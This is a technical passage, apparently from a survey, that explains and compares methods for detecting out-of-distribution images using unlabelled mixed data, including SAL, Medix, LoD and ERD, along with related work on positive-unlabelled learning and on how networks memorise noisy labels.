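2. The classifier's error on labelled inliers must stay below a set level.

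The first limit makes the mixed pool usable. The share of the pool that the detector accepts is

A_wild = (1−π) A_in + π A_out

where A_in and A_out are the shares of inliers and outliers that it accepts. If a is 0.05, A_in cannot fall below 0.95. Once it reaches that floor, the only way to accept less of the pool is to reject more outliers. With π = 0.1, the inliers alone contribute 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A detector at the floor that accepts 0.865 of the pool must therefore accept 10% of the outliers.

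The same arithmetic makes rare outliers difficult. An error of one percentage point in A_wild becomes an error of ten points in A_out. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound on the detector's error that contains this factor of 1/π. The proof covers two known classes and requires a model whose capacity to fit random labels shrinks as the data grows. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that large networks generally fail that requirement, but they expect weight penalties and a low learning rate to limit the problem.

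In practice, training replaces the yes-or-no errors with smooth losses and each limit with a penalty. If a limit is still violated at the end of an epoch, its penalty's weight increases. No step needs a clean set of outliers, and Shah calls this the most realistic assumption of any method in the apple-leaf comparison.

### SAL filters the pool first

SAL (Separate And Learn) is the two-stage method built on Du and colleagues' gradient score. For a wild sample x, the score is

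τ(x) = ⟨g(x) − ḡ, v⟩²

Here g(x) is the sample's gradient under its predicted class, and ḡ is the labelled inliers' average gradient under their true labels. The unit vector v maximises the sum of the scores over the pool, so it is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred gradients g(x) − ḡ. Wild samples that score above a threshold T become candidate outliers, and T can be set so that 95% of the labelled inliers score below it. A binary detector then learns to distinguish the labelled inliers from the candidates, while the classifier continues to train.

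Suppose the centred gradients of three samples are (0.1, 0), (0, −0.1) and (3, 1). The direction v is then (0.95, 0.32), almost entirely because of the third sample, and the scores are 0.009, 0.001 and 10. The filter works if inliers have gradients close to the average and outliers have gradients far from it, preferably in a shared direction.

On the Places365 pools in the table above, SAL had an FPR95 between 1.27% and 6.21%. On CIFAR-100 at π = 0.1, its average FPR95 over five outlier sets was 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for WOODS and 18.89% for Outlier Exposure.

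### When SAL's filter is guaranteed to work

Du and colleagues prove limits on both of the filter's errors. Leaving out the sampling terms, which shrink as the data grows, the share of inliers that it wrongly flags is at most

ERR_in ≤ 8βR* / T

R* is the lowest average loss that the classifier could reach on inliers, and β limits how quickly gradients change with the weights. For the share of outliers that the filter misses, the main error is zero if

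ζ ≥ 2.011 √(8βR*) + 1.011 √π

The theorem assumes that the average predicted-label gradient on the pool differs from the average on inliers by at least the discrepancy ζ, for every setting of the weights that classifies inliers well. It also assumes smooth losses and bounded weights, and it holds with probability at least 0.9.

Since the pool is a mixture, its average gradient is π times as far from the inliers' average as the outliers' average is. If R* is close to zero, the outliers' average must lie more than about 1.011/√π from the inliers' average, which is 1.4 for π = 0.5, 3.2 for π = 0.1 and 10 for π = 0.01. With Textures as the outliers and π = 0.5, Du and colleagues measured a distance between the pool and the inliers (ζ) of 2.49, well above the required 0.71. But a measurement on trained networks cannot cover every possible setting of the weights.

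The sampling terms are a bigger obstacle. One of them grows as √(d / (π²n)), where d is the number of weights and n the number of labelled inliers. With the 25,000 labelled images of the experiments and π = 0.1, it exceeds 1 once d exceeds 250, unless the constant in front is very small. Real networks have many more weights than that, and an upper limit above 100% on an error rate is uninformative. The theorem explains why the filter should work with enough data, but finding the actual error rates requires experiments.

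In pools with Textures at π = 0.1, the filter missed 17% of the outliers when the inliers came from CIFAR-10 and 30% when they came from CIFAR-100. It wrongly flagged 1.8% and 3.7% of the inliers, respectively.

### Medix uses a median instead

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) uses the same predicted-label gradients but replaces the projection with a median. It takes the median of each gradient coordinate over the pool, then measures how far the resulting vector lies from the labelled inliers' average gradient. Adding images of house numbers to a pool of CIFAR-10 images steadily increased this distance, so the filter tries to reduce it. The filter calculates how much removing each sample would reduce the distance, removes the k samples with the largest effect, and repeats until further removals make little difference. The removed samples become the candidate outliers for a detector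 like SAL's.

Extreme values hardly affect a median. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 3, and removing either the 4 or the 100 changes it to 2.5. In any one coordinate, a gradient's effect on the median depends only on which side of the median it falls.

Abbas and colleagues' guarantee covers an ideal filter that finds the best possible subset and is given the number of inliers in the pool. The greedy procedure only approximates that filter. The limit on wrongly flagged inliers includes the term π/(1−π), which reaches 100% at π = 0.5, the value in their main experiments. The limit on missed outliers includes (1−π)/(2π), which exceeds 100% whenever π is below one third. Like SAL's theorem, the result for outliers assumes that the outliers' average gradient is clearly separated from the inliers'.

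Medix beats WOODS on the CIFAR benchmarks, but WOODS does better with ImageNet as the inliers and Textures as the outliers, at 5.43% against 7.53% for Medix. The Medix result tables do not include SAL, but their CIFAR-100 figures for Outlier Exposure, energy training and WOODS are identical to those Du and colleagues report for π = 0.5. SAL averages 1.4% in Du and colleagues' results, and Medix averages about 5% in its own, so Medix's median does not appear to improve on SAL's projection.

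### Do the filters inherit the classifier's bias?

Geng and colleagues argue that all these methods still suffer from model bias, because labelled inliers dominate the training. They consider the problem especially serious for methods that filter first. The mathematics of the gradient supports them. For cross-entropy and a predicted class ŷ,

g(x) = J(x)ᵀ (p − e_ŷ)

where e_ŷ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, and J(x) describes how the logits respond to the weights. With two classes and a confidence of 0.99, p − e_ŷ is (−0.01, 0.01), which has length 0.014. At a confidence of 0.6 the length is 0.57. This is 40 times as large, and because SAL squares the projection, the score can differ by a factor of 1,600.

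Having more classes changes little, because with K classes the length of p − e_ŷ always lies between √(K/(K−1)) and √2 times (1 − MSP), so the MSP determines it to within a factor of √2. Training also brings the average inlier gradient close to zero, so subtracting it does not make a small gradient stand out. If the classifier confidently labels a dog as a truck, the dog's gradient is therefore close to zero, near those of real trucks. Such images violate the assumption of SAL's theorem because they hardly move the average gradient of the unlabelled pool.

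The filter needs the predicted label to keep the inliers' gradients near the origin, but this label also hides confident outliers by giving them small gradients. When Du and colleagues used random labels instead, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.88% to 57.39%. With 100 classes, a random label is nearly always wrong, so even a clear inlier gets a large gradient.

Still, these filters detect outliers much better than confidence does. The factor J(x) depends on the network's internal features, and SAL looks for a direction in which the outliers' gradients agree. SAL's τ, used as a detection score without the second stage, had an average FPR95 of 33.58% on CIFAR-100, against 79.94% for MSP. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 16.89% and 50.04%, although MSP had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.911 against 0.907. Du and colleagues also replaced τ with GradNorm, which uses only the length, not the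 direction, of a gradient towards a uniform output. With GradNorm, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 after the second stage was 23.84%, so the direction evidently matters.

Abbas and colleagues tested confidence itself as the filter. They flagged the wild samples with low MSP and trained the same kind of detector on them:

| Inliers and outliers | MSP alone | MSP filter, then detector | Medix |
|---|---|---|---|
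| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 48.49% | 24.18% | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10, Textures | 59.28% | 52.62% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 84.59% | 35.43% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-100, Textures | 83.29% | 55.54% | 8.02% |

If predicted-label gradients contained only confidence, the last two columns should be similar. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Abbas and colleagues chose Medix's settings to maximise detection performance, which requires known outliers. In another test, they discarded the wild samples with confidence below 0.6, about 16% of the total, and FPR95 stayed at 0.01%. The filter evidently did not depend on the least confident samples, at least for this easy pair of datasets.

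The second stage also makes up for many of the filter's errors. In the CIFAR-100 pool with Textures and π = 0.1, SAL's filter catches 70% of the outliers (7% of the pool) but also flags 3.7% of the inliers (3.3% of the pool), so almost a third of the candidates are inliers. The final detector still has an FPR95 of 5.73%, presumably because the labelled inliers outweigh the mislabelled ones and the missed outliers look enough like the others for the detector to detect them.

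The detector can learn to catch outliers that the filter missed only if they resemble the ones the filter caught. In most of these experiments, each pool contains outliers from one dataset, and the test outliers come from the same dataset. If a clinic's pool contained two new diseases and the classifier misclassified one of them with high confidence, the filter could collect examples of only the other. The detector would then have no examples from which to learn what the misclassified disease looks like.

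Results are worse when the test outliers differ from those in the pool. When the pool's outliers came from a broad collection of 300,000 images, SAL's average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 on the five usual outlier sets was 7.5%, compared with 0.71% when the pool and test outliers matched. Medix, trained on CIFAR-100 with the same collection, had an FPR95 of 41.29% on house numbers, compared with 0.16% when the pool included house numbers.

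Near outliers remain difficult to detect even when the unlabelled pool contains the same kind of outliers as the test set. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and CIFAR-100 as both the pool and test outliers, SAL had an FPR95 of 24.51% and WOODS 38.92%. When the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 were the inliers and the other 50 the outliers, the figures were 29.71% and 41.28%. Near outliers should be the ones that the classifier most often mistakes for inliers with high confidence, so the results fit Geng and colleagues' objection, but they do not prove it because near outliers are hard for any detector. A more direct test would sort the outliers that the filter misses by the classifier's confidence.

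## How does giving all unlabelled data one extra label separate the outliers?

SAL and Medix rely on the classifier's predicted class, so they can miss outliers that the classifier confidently mistakes for known classes. LoD (loss-difference OOD detection) doesn't use the prediction. Geng and colleagues give every unlabelled image the extra label K+1, which is correct for the outliers and wrong for the inliers, and train an ordinary classifier on these images and the labelled inliers together. A network fits correct labels more easily than wrong ones, so the outliers should end up with lower losses than the unlabelled inliers.

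Suppose a classifier is trained on labelled pictures of cars and trucks, and the unlabelled pool contains more cars and trucks and some dogs. Every picture in the pool gets the label "class 3". Nothing in the training data contradicts this label for the dogs. But the labelled set contains many pictures similar to each truck in the pool, all labelled "truck", so the network can fully fit "class 3" to a pool truck only by memorising that picture.

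### The LoD procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Label every wild sample K+1.
2. Train a classifier with K+1 classes on the labelled inliers and the wild samples, and record the loss of each wild sample in every epoch (one pass through the training data).
3. Average each wild sample's losses over all epochs.
4. Divide the averages into two clusters with K-means, and take the low-loss cluster as the candidate outliers.
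5. Train a detector to distinguish the candidates from the labelled inliers, together with a classifier for the K known classes.

The training loss in step 2 is

L = (1/n_in) Σ −log p_y(x) + (1/n_wild) Σ −log p_(K+1)(x)

The first sum runs over the n_in labelled images in a batch, each with its true class y, and the second over the n_wild wild images. In the experiments, each batch had 96 labelled and 32 wild images, and training lasted 100 epochs.

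K-means sorts values into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each value to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. With two groups, the boundary lies halfway between the centres. Suppose six wild images have average losses of 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The centres settle at 1.7 and 0.43, which puts the boundary at 1.07, and the last three images become candidate outliers. The image with a loss of 0.8 is doubtful, but the method has no third group for such cases.

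### Model bias and the choice of threshold

The first of Geng and colleagues' two aims was to remove model bias. The extra label helps by giving the dogs their own class, so that learning the features that distinguish them from trucks reduces the training loss.

Geng and colleagues go further and argue that labelled inliers and wild outliers "jointly dominate" the training. They split the loss into separate averages for labelled inliers, wild inliers and wild outliers, which gives each group a third of the total weight. This differs from the loss above, which takes a single average over all wild images and so gives labelled inliers a weight of 1, wild inliers 1−π and wild outliers π. At an outlier share π of 0.1, the outliers account for only 5% of the total weight. The correct labels of inliers do outweigh the wrong ones, but only narrowly, by 1 to 0.9.

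A small weight may still be enough, since no labelled image conflicts with the label of a clear outlier. Bias could also return in the step 5 detector, which starts from a classifier trained only on labelled inliers, with one extra linear layer on top of the last features. If those features don't distinguish dogs from trucks, the later training has to change them.

The second aim was to avoid choosing a threshold. A filter's best cutoff depends on how the outliers score, which someone with only a mixed pool can't look up. SAL sets its cutoff from the labelled inliers, whereas K-means calculates one from the losses in the pool.

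### How large should the gap be?

Geng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss gap in a simplified two-class model. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, gives the size of the gap for an ideal network that can represent any probabilities but has not memorised individual labels. It also assumes that the labelled inliers and the inliers in the pool come from the same distribution.

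At an input x, the labelled data has density p_in(x) and the pool has density

p_wild(x) = (1−π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)

Both terms of the loss have the same weight, so x contributes

−p_in(x) Σ_k P(k | x, in) log p_k − p_wild(x) log p_(K+1)

where k runs over the K known classes. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual shares of the labels at x. The best probability for the extra class is therefore

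p_(K+1) = p_wild(x) / (p_in(x) + p_wild(x))

Let r = p_out(x) / p_in(x), which measures how much more typical the input is of the outliers than of the inliers. Dividing by p_in(x) gives

p_(K+1) = (1 − π + πr) / (2 − π + πr)

As r grows, this probability rises, so the loss −log p_(K+1) falls. A clear inlier has r = 0 and a loss of −log[(1−π)/(2−π)]. For a clear outlier, r is so large that the probability is practically 1 and the loss practically 0.

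| r | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear inlier) | 0.75 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| very large (clear outlier) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is widest when most of the pool consists of outliers, because the pool then contains few mislabelled inliers that would train the network to predict the extra class for inliers. The gap narrows as outliers become rarer, but for clear cases it never falls below log 2, or about 0.69.

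The probabilities of the individual known classes, P(k | x, in), do not appear in the result. A photograph that could equally be a car or a truck has the same ideal loss as an unmistakable truck, whereas its MSP would be much lower. Images of rare classes also have the same ideal loss as images of common ones, as long as each class makes up the same share of the labelled inliers as of the inliers in the pool. The extra-class loss therefore avoids two biases of softmax confidence, at least in the ideal case.

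The formula also gives the boundary K-means would choose. If a pool with π = 0.1 contained only clear inliers and clear outliers, the boundary would be at a loss of 0.37, halfway between 0.75 and 0, which corresponds to an r of about 13. This pool has nine inliers for every outlier, so an image is more likely to be an outlier once r exceeds 9, and K-means is slightly too strict about labelling images as outliers. At π = 0.5 the K-means boundary is at r = 1.7 and the ideal one at 1, and at π = 0.9 they are at about 0.4 and 0.1. The K-means boundary moves in the right direction as π changes, even though the algorithm isn't given π.

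Actual losses will differ from these values. An untrained network with 100 known classes and the extra label gives each a probability of about 1/101, so both groups start with a loss near 4.6, and the average includes these early epochs. If the network eventually memorised every label, all the losses would fall close to 0 and the gap would disappear.

### Does the batch ratio change the gap?

In the loss that Geng and colleagues print, each kind of image has its own average. The ratio of 96 labelled to 32 wild images then has no effect on the relative weight of the two terms, because a labelled image counts for 1/96 and a wild image for 1/32. A program could just as easily take a single average over all 128 images. The labelled term would then weigh three times as much as the wild term, and the best probability for the extra class would be

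p_(K+1) = p_wild(x) / (3 p_in(x) + p_wild(x))

A clear inlier's loss would rise to 1.47, 1.95 and 3.43 at the three outlier shares, while a clear outlier's would stay at 0.

Geng and colleagues found that more labelled images per wild image usually improved detection. With four CIFAR-10 classes as the inliers and ten CIFAR-100 classes as the outliers, the final detector's FPR95 fell from 8.30% at a labelled-to-wild ratio of 1:6 to 1.13% at 6:1. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers and Places as the outliers, the best ratio was 3:1. They attribute the improvement to the correct labels dominating at higher ratios, which is consistent with taking a single average over the batch.

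But the experiment doesn't prove that the code works this way. Even with separate averages, the ratio determines how many images go into each average, and so how noisy it is. The two versions produce noticeably different gaps, so anyone reproducing LoD would need to check which averaging the released code uses.

### Why wrong labels leave the ranking intact

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analyse the same extra class in the simpler case where every image given the extra label is an outlier. They prove that the probability an ideal classifier gives the extra class is then the probability that the input is an outlier. As a detector, the ideal classifier with K+1 classes is equivalent to one with only two classes, "inlier" and "outlier".

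LoD puts a mixed pool in the place of the clean outliers. Its extra class therefore estimates the probability that an image came from the pool and not from the labelled set, which sounds much less useful. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, had already shown why it is nearly as good. Dividing the density of the pool by that of the inliers gives

p_wild / p_in = (1−π) + π (p_out / p_in)

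For any π above 0, the left side rises whenever p_out / p_in does, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. The best test for telling the pool from the labelled inliers is therefore also the best test for telling outliers from inliers, and finding it does not require knowing π. This holds for any distribution of outliers, whereas flagging whatever is rare among the inliers is optimal only if the outliers are spread evenly over the region where inliers occur.

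Mixing does make outliers harder to detect when data is limited. In Blanchard and colleagues' theorem, errors in distinguishing the pool from the labelled inliers can become errors up to 1/π times as large on outliers. The same factor makes rare outliers difficult for WOODS.

In the ideal case, only the distinction between labelled and wild images matters, but the K class labels can still help a real network. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a two-class detector either alone or in a network that also classified CIFAR-10. Sharing the network lowered the detector's average FPR95 from 23.49% to 19.56%, presumably because the class labels led to better features. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, the improvement was small, from 32.50% to 31.86%.

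Their experiments also contain a warning about using the extra class to score new images. The training outliers were ordinary photographs from the OpenImages collection, and the inliers were CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the plain classifier's confidence with two scores from a network that had an extra class. One score was the probability that an image does not belong to the extra class, and the other was the highest probability among the known classes. The table gives FPR95:

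| Test outliers | Plain confidence | Not in the extra class | Highest known class |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 47.87% | 2.36% | 7.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 72.00% | 55.16% |

The extra class detected house numbers very well, but it did worse than plain softmax confidence on the near outliers of CIFAR-100. Its probability measures how closely an image resembles the training outliers, and CIFAR-100 images may not resemble them. The filter in LoD avoids this mismatch because it only scores images from the pool it trained on. The mismatch can still affect the detector in step 5, which scores new images.

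### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

LoD is a form of positive-unlabelled learning, which learns to separate two classes when only one of them has labels. In LoD, the inliers are the positives and the outliers are the negatives. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, used a specialised database of 2,453 proteins as their labelled positives and 4,906 records from a general protein database as their unlabelled data. A manual search found that 348 of the unlabelled records belonged in the specialised database. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) studies unlabelled data that contains K known classes plus one new class, a problem that becomes positive-unlabelled learning when K = 1.

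Elkan and Noto trained a classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled examples. They proved that its ideal output is the true probability of being positive multiplied by a constant c, the chance that a positive example has a label. If c is 0.2, an example that is certainly positive gets an output of only 0.2, but the outputs still rank examples correctly. In LoD with equal weights, c is 1/(2−π), or 0.53 at π = 0.1. A clear inlier's known classes therefore get a total probability of 0.53, which leaves 0.47 for the extra class and gives the loss of 0.75 in the table above.

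This shared starting point doesn't settle how to handle the mislabelled positives. LoD's closest forerunner is the method in *Beyond Myopia* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2023), a paper that shares three authors with LoD. Its loss is the two-class version of LoD's, with equally large batches of labelled and unlabelled examples. Wang and colleagues found that this training worked very well at first but quickly deteriorated. The range of thresholds separating the groups also shrank during training, so they warned against relying on the raw scores or losses.

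They looked at the trend of each example's score instead. The score is the network's probability that the example is positive, recorded once per epoch. It fell steadily for negatives, while for positives it tended to rise before it fell or fluctuated. A simple version of their trend measure averages the change over every pair of epochs:

S = 2 / (t(t−1)) · Σ_{i<j} (p_j − p_i)

Here t is the number of epochs and p_i is the score in epoch i. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give a trend of −0.27, and reversing their order gives +0.27. The version used in practice compresses large changes so that a few jumps don't dominate the trend. An algorithm then splits the examples at a natural break in the trends.

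On two versions of CIFAR-10, this method correctly classified 91.42% and 91.17% of the unlabelled training images. The network trained with the basic loss reached 89.56% and 85.46%, even when the test set was used to choose the best epoch. An image's history over training apparently contains information that a single epoch does not. LoD records such a history but reduces it to a mean, which is the same for both orders in the example. Geng and colleagues say they use the mean for efficiency.

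Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, use the loss during training instead of afterwards. They label the whole pool negative. In every epoch, they rank the pool by loss, leave out the share with the highest losses, which are probably positives, and train on the rest. The network is therefore not trained to memorise the wrong labels of the examples left out. With five CIFAR-10 classes as positives and the other five as negatives, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 76.9% for training on the whole pool and stopping at the best moment.

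The method requires the number of examples to leave out, so Garg and colleagues also estimate the share of positives in the pool. They look for a high score that hardly any negatives exceed. If 50% of held-out labelled positives and 45% of the pool exceed it, the share is about 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. LoD uses K-means instead of this estimate.

A different approach keeps the whole pool and corrects the loss. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, rearrange the mixture formula:

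π p_out(x) = p_wild(x) − (1−π) p_in(x)

We can estimate everything on the right side from data once π is known. Zhang and colleagues treat the pool as the extra class and use the labelled inliers to subtract what the pool's inliers contribute to the loss. With this correction, a clear inlier should get an extra-class probability of 0 instead of 0.47. Because of the subtraction, deep networks can push the corrected loss below zero by overfitting, so Zhang and colleagues use a version that prevents this.

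*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) notes that with a symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid loss, the correction only requires weighting the labelled positives by twice the share of positives in the pool. With 90% inliers, the weight is 1.8. An input then counts as an inlier if 1.8 p_in exceeds p_wild, which is the same as 0.9 p_in exceeding 0.1 p_out, the correct dividing line for this pool. LoD's equal weights would put the line at p_in = p_out, where an image from the pool is nine times as likely to be an inlier as an outlier, so LoD needs a separate step to find the boundary.

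### When two clusters give the wrong answer

K-means returns two groups even if the pool contains no outliers. With π = 0, labelled and wild images come from the same distribution, so the ideal loss is 0.69 for every image and the recorded losses differ only because of noise and finite data. If they form a single bell-shaped hump, K-means splits it in the middle and marks half of the inliers as outliers. The detector in step 5 would then have to learn a difference that doesn't exist. Blanchard and colleagues treat π = 0 as a separate case and offer a statistical test for whether the pool contains any novelties, which LoD lacks.

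Very rare outliers can cause nearly the same failure. K-means tries to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster centres, and a tiny cluster contributes little to that sum. Suppose 1% of the pool are clear outliers with a loss of 0, and the inliers' losses are normally distributed around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best two-cluster split then cuts through the inliers at about 0.68, so K-means flags about 430 out of 1,000 images, of which only 10 are outliers. The smallest outlier share in Geng and colleagues' experiments was 10%, and at that share the inliers' losses would need to be about twice as spread out for this to happen.

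Some inliers can also look like outliers. Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled examples are a random sample of all positives, and the derivation of the loss gap needs the same assumption. A clinic might violate this assumption by labelling the textbook cases and leaving the difficult ones in the unlabelled pool. The labelled set would then contain few examples similar to the difficult cases to counteract their extra label, so their losses would fall along with those of the outliers. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* treats pool positives that are hard to separate from negatives as an unsolved part of the problem.

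A change in how often the known classes occur has a similar effect. Suppose a skin condition makes up 1% of the labelled inliers but 5% of the inliers in a pool with π = 0.1, perhaps because of the season. The pool's density for such images is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 times that of the labelled set. The ideal extra-class probability is therefore 4.5 / 5.5, which gives a loss of 0.20. This is below the K-means boundary of 0.37, so LoD would send images of a known condition to the detector as examples of an unknown one. Zhang and colleagues handle such changes by estimating each known class's share of the pool separately.

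Near outliers have the opposite problem, because their losses can be close to those of inliers. Suppose a new disease has an appearance ten times as common among the outliers as among the inliers. At π = 0.1, these images have an ideal loss of 0.42, and K-means with a boundary at 0.37 puts them with the inliers. At π = 0.5, their loss is 0.17 and the boundary is 0.55, so K-means flags them. The filter can therefore miss the disease when it is rare and catch it when it is common. Blanchard and colleagues describe this effect more generally, explaining that a single novelty among many similar inliers looks normal, but many such novelties make the pool visibly denser in that region than the labelled data.

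More data does not help separate outliers that look exactly like inliers. Garg and colleagues point out that the share of positives in a pool is not well defined without further assumptions. For example, a pool might contain 70% known conditions and 30% new disease, with a third of the new disease's photographs indistinguishable from known conditions. This pool has exactly the same distribution as one with 80% known conditions and 20% of something clearly different. No loss computed from the images can therefore identify the 10% of photographs that show the new disease but look like known conditions.

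## Why does the loss gap appear, and how long does it last?

LoD's loss gap closes once the network has memorised every label, including the wrong ones. The method therefore works only if the network fits the outliers long before it memorises the inliers' wrong labels.

### Shared patterns come first

Earlier experiments had shown that a network can fit completely random labels, which led researchers to suspect that networks also learn real images by memorising each one. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. In some runs they replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images rose during a first period, called early learning, and peaked before the network had fitted its training labels. It then fell during a second period, called memorisation, as the network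 fitted the random labels.

A wrong label takes longer to fit because no other image supports it. Thousands of truck images labelled "truck" push the weights in a common direction, so learning from one helps the network fit the rest. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that the gradients of noisy examples are inconsistent and partly cancel. Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, make the order of learning easier to analyse. They learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first and memorise noise late, according to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021).

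Arpit and colleagues also found that larger networks memorise faster, and that more training data slows the fitting of noise much more than the fitting of real data. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slowed the memorisation of random labels but did little harm to learning from real ones.

### Why memorisation follows

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 40% of the labels. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images. Later it predicted the wrong labels instead.

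They explain the change with the gradient. In a linear classifier, an image x contributes x · (p − y) to the gradient for each class, where p is the predicted probability of the class and y is 1 if the image has that label and 0 otherwise. The size of p − y determines how strongly the image affects the weights. Before training, all images have about equal influence, so the correctly labeled majority determines the gradient's direction.

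Suppose 90% of the truck pictures are labelled "truck" and 10% are labelled "car". When the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.6, each correct label pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.4, and each wrong one pushes it down with a strength of 0.6. The total upward push is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the total downward push is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the probability rises. At a probability of 0.9, both totals are 0.09, and the features that all trucks share stop changing. But each mislabelled truck still pushes nine times as hard as a correctly labelled one. Further training can reduce its loss only through details peculiar to that picture, which amounts to memorising it.

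Liu, Razavian and colleagues prove that both phases occur in a linear model with two classes. The classes are clouds of points with spread σ around +v and −v, where v is a unit vector. During early learning the gradient points largely along v, and accuracy on the mislabelled points rises from chance to almost 100%. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every label. It can do this because the points have nearly as many dimensions as there are samples, which leaves enough directions other than v to fit each mislabelled point. Memorisation therefore doesn't require a deep network, although depth may affect its speed.

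### From early learning to a loss filter

If wrong labels keep a high loss for longer, a high loss during training is evidence of a wrong label. *CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) builds a filter on this principle. It trains a network on the noisy data and records the loss of every sample in every epoch. On CIFAR-100 with 17% wrong labels, the average loss of correctly labelled images fell steadily. The average for mislabelled images stayed roughly constant for a long time before falling, and the network eventually fitted every label. Yue and Jha found similar gaps in all the datasets they tried.

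The loss curves of single images vary much more than these averages. CTRL therefore caps each loss at twice that of an untrained network, about 9.2 for 100 classes, and smooths each curve over five epochs. It then works as follows:

1. Divide training into one, two or four windows of equal length.
2. Within each window, run K-means on the loss curves of all images with the same label.
3. Mark the images in the cluster or clusters with the highest losses as mislabelled.
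4. Accept a label as correct if enough windows leave it unmarked.

The second step treats each label separately because some classes have higher losses than others even when all the labels are correct. Yue and Jha then remove the flagged images and train a new network. When about 20% of the labels were wrong, this raised accuracy by more than 10%.

LoD simplifies the procedure to one average per image and one clustering. It resembles O2U-Net, an older method that sorts samples by their average training loss and needs the user to specify how many labels are wrong. Yue and Jha note that average losses don't form two clear groups when fewer than about 20% of the labels are wrong. The correct labels then have a long tail of high losses, which overlaps with the losses of the much smaller group of wrong labels. LoD could have the same problem in a pool with π = 0.9, where mislabelled inliers are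 the small group and outliers form the tail.

### Hard samples can look mislabelled

The long tail consists of images that have correct labels but are hard to learn. Arpit and colleagues found many such images in real data. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 random starts, and it almost always classified some images correctly and others wrongly. When the inputs were noise, the network's accuracy varied much less from one input to another. High loss early in training can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the image is unusual.

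Filters that select only low-loss images therefore favour easy ones. According to Liu, Razavian and colleagues, this slows learning, because easy images have small gradients, and the selected images may be too uniform for the network to generalise well.

In LoD, the outliers are the correctly labelled samples in the pool. The filter can miss the hard ones, which will mostly be near outliers because every labelled image that resembles them has a different label. Training the first network for longer would lower their losses, but it would also give the network time to memorise the inliers.

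### ERD uses disagreement instead of loss

Țifrea and colleagues had already used early learning to detect outliers several years before LoD. Their method, Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement (ERD), fine-tunes several copies of one classifier so that they disagree about outliers but agree about inliers:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled inliers.
2. Pick a few of the known classes, for example three, at random.
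3. For each of these classes, give the whole pool that class as its label and fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the labelled inliers and the pool together.
4. Stop each copy at the epoch where it is most accurate on held-out inliers.
5. Score an image by how much the copies disagree about it.

Suppose the known classes are cars, cats and trucks, and the pool also contains dogs. One copy trains with the whole pool labelled "car", another with it labelled "cat" and a third with it labelled "truck". All three still classify a truck correctly, because the correctly labelled trucks outweigh the mislabelled ones and training stops before the copies memorise the wrong labels. There are no correctly labelled dogs to offset the artificial labels, so the three copies classify a dog as a car, a cat and a truck respectively.

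A single copy would not be enough, because if the pool is labeled "truck", dogs and real trucks both end up with a low loss. LoD needs only one network because its label, K+1, is wrong for every inlier.

The disagreement between two copies with softmax outputs p and q is the total variation distance:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

The distance between two outputs is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. ERD's score is the average distance over all pairs of copies. If the three copies give a dog the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), every distance is 0.85, so the score is also 0.85.

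This score treats ambiguous inliers better than softmax confidence does. If a picture could equally show a car or a truck, all the copies may give each class a probability of 0.5, which means low confidence but no disagreement. Taking the entropy of the copies' average output would lose this distinction. Țifrea and colleagues tried both scores with five copies on six pairs of datasets, and the average AUROC was 0.94 for disagreement and 0.77 for entropy. In ordinary ensembles, whose members are too similar to disagree much, the choice of score made almost no difference.

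ERD can also score images that arrive after training, since it needs only the copies' outputs. It did about as well on new images as on the pool it had trained on.

### What the theory behind ERD assumes

Țifrea and colleagues prove that a good stopping time exists in a simplified setting. At that time, a two-layer network has fitted the labelled inliers, the outliers and those pool inliers that happen to belong to the artificial class, but not the mislabelled inliers. The proof builds on an earlier theorem about label noise and makes these assumptions:

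- The data forms tight clusters of similar size, and clusters with different labels lie well apart.
- Outliers never share a cluster with inliers of a class other than the artificial one.
- Only a small share of each cluster has a wrong label.
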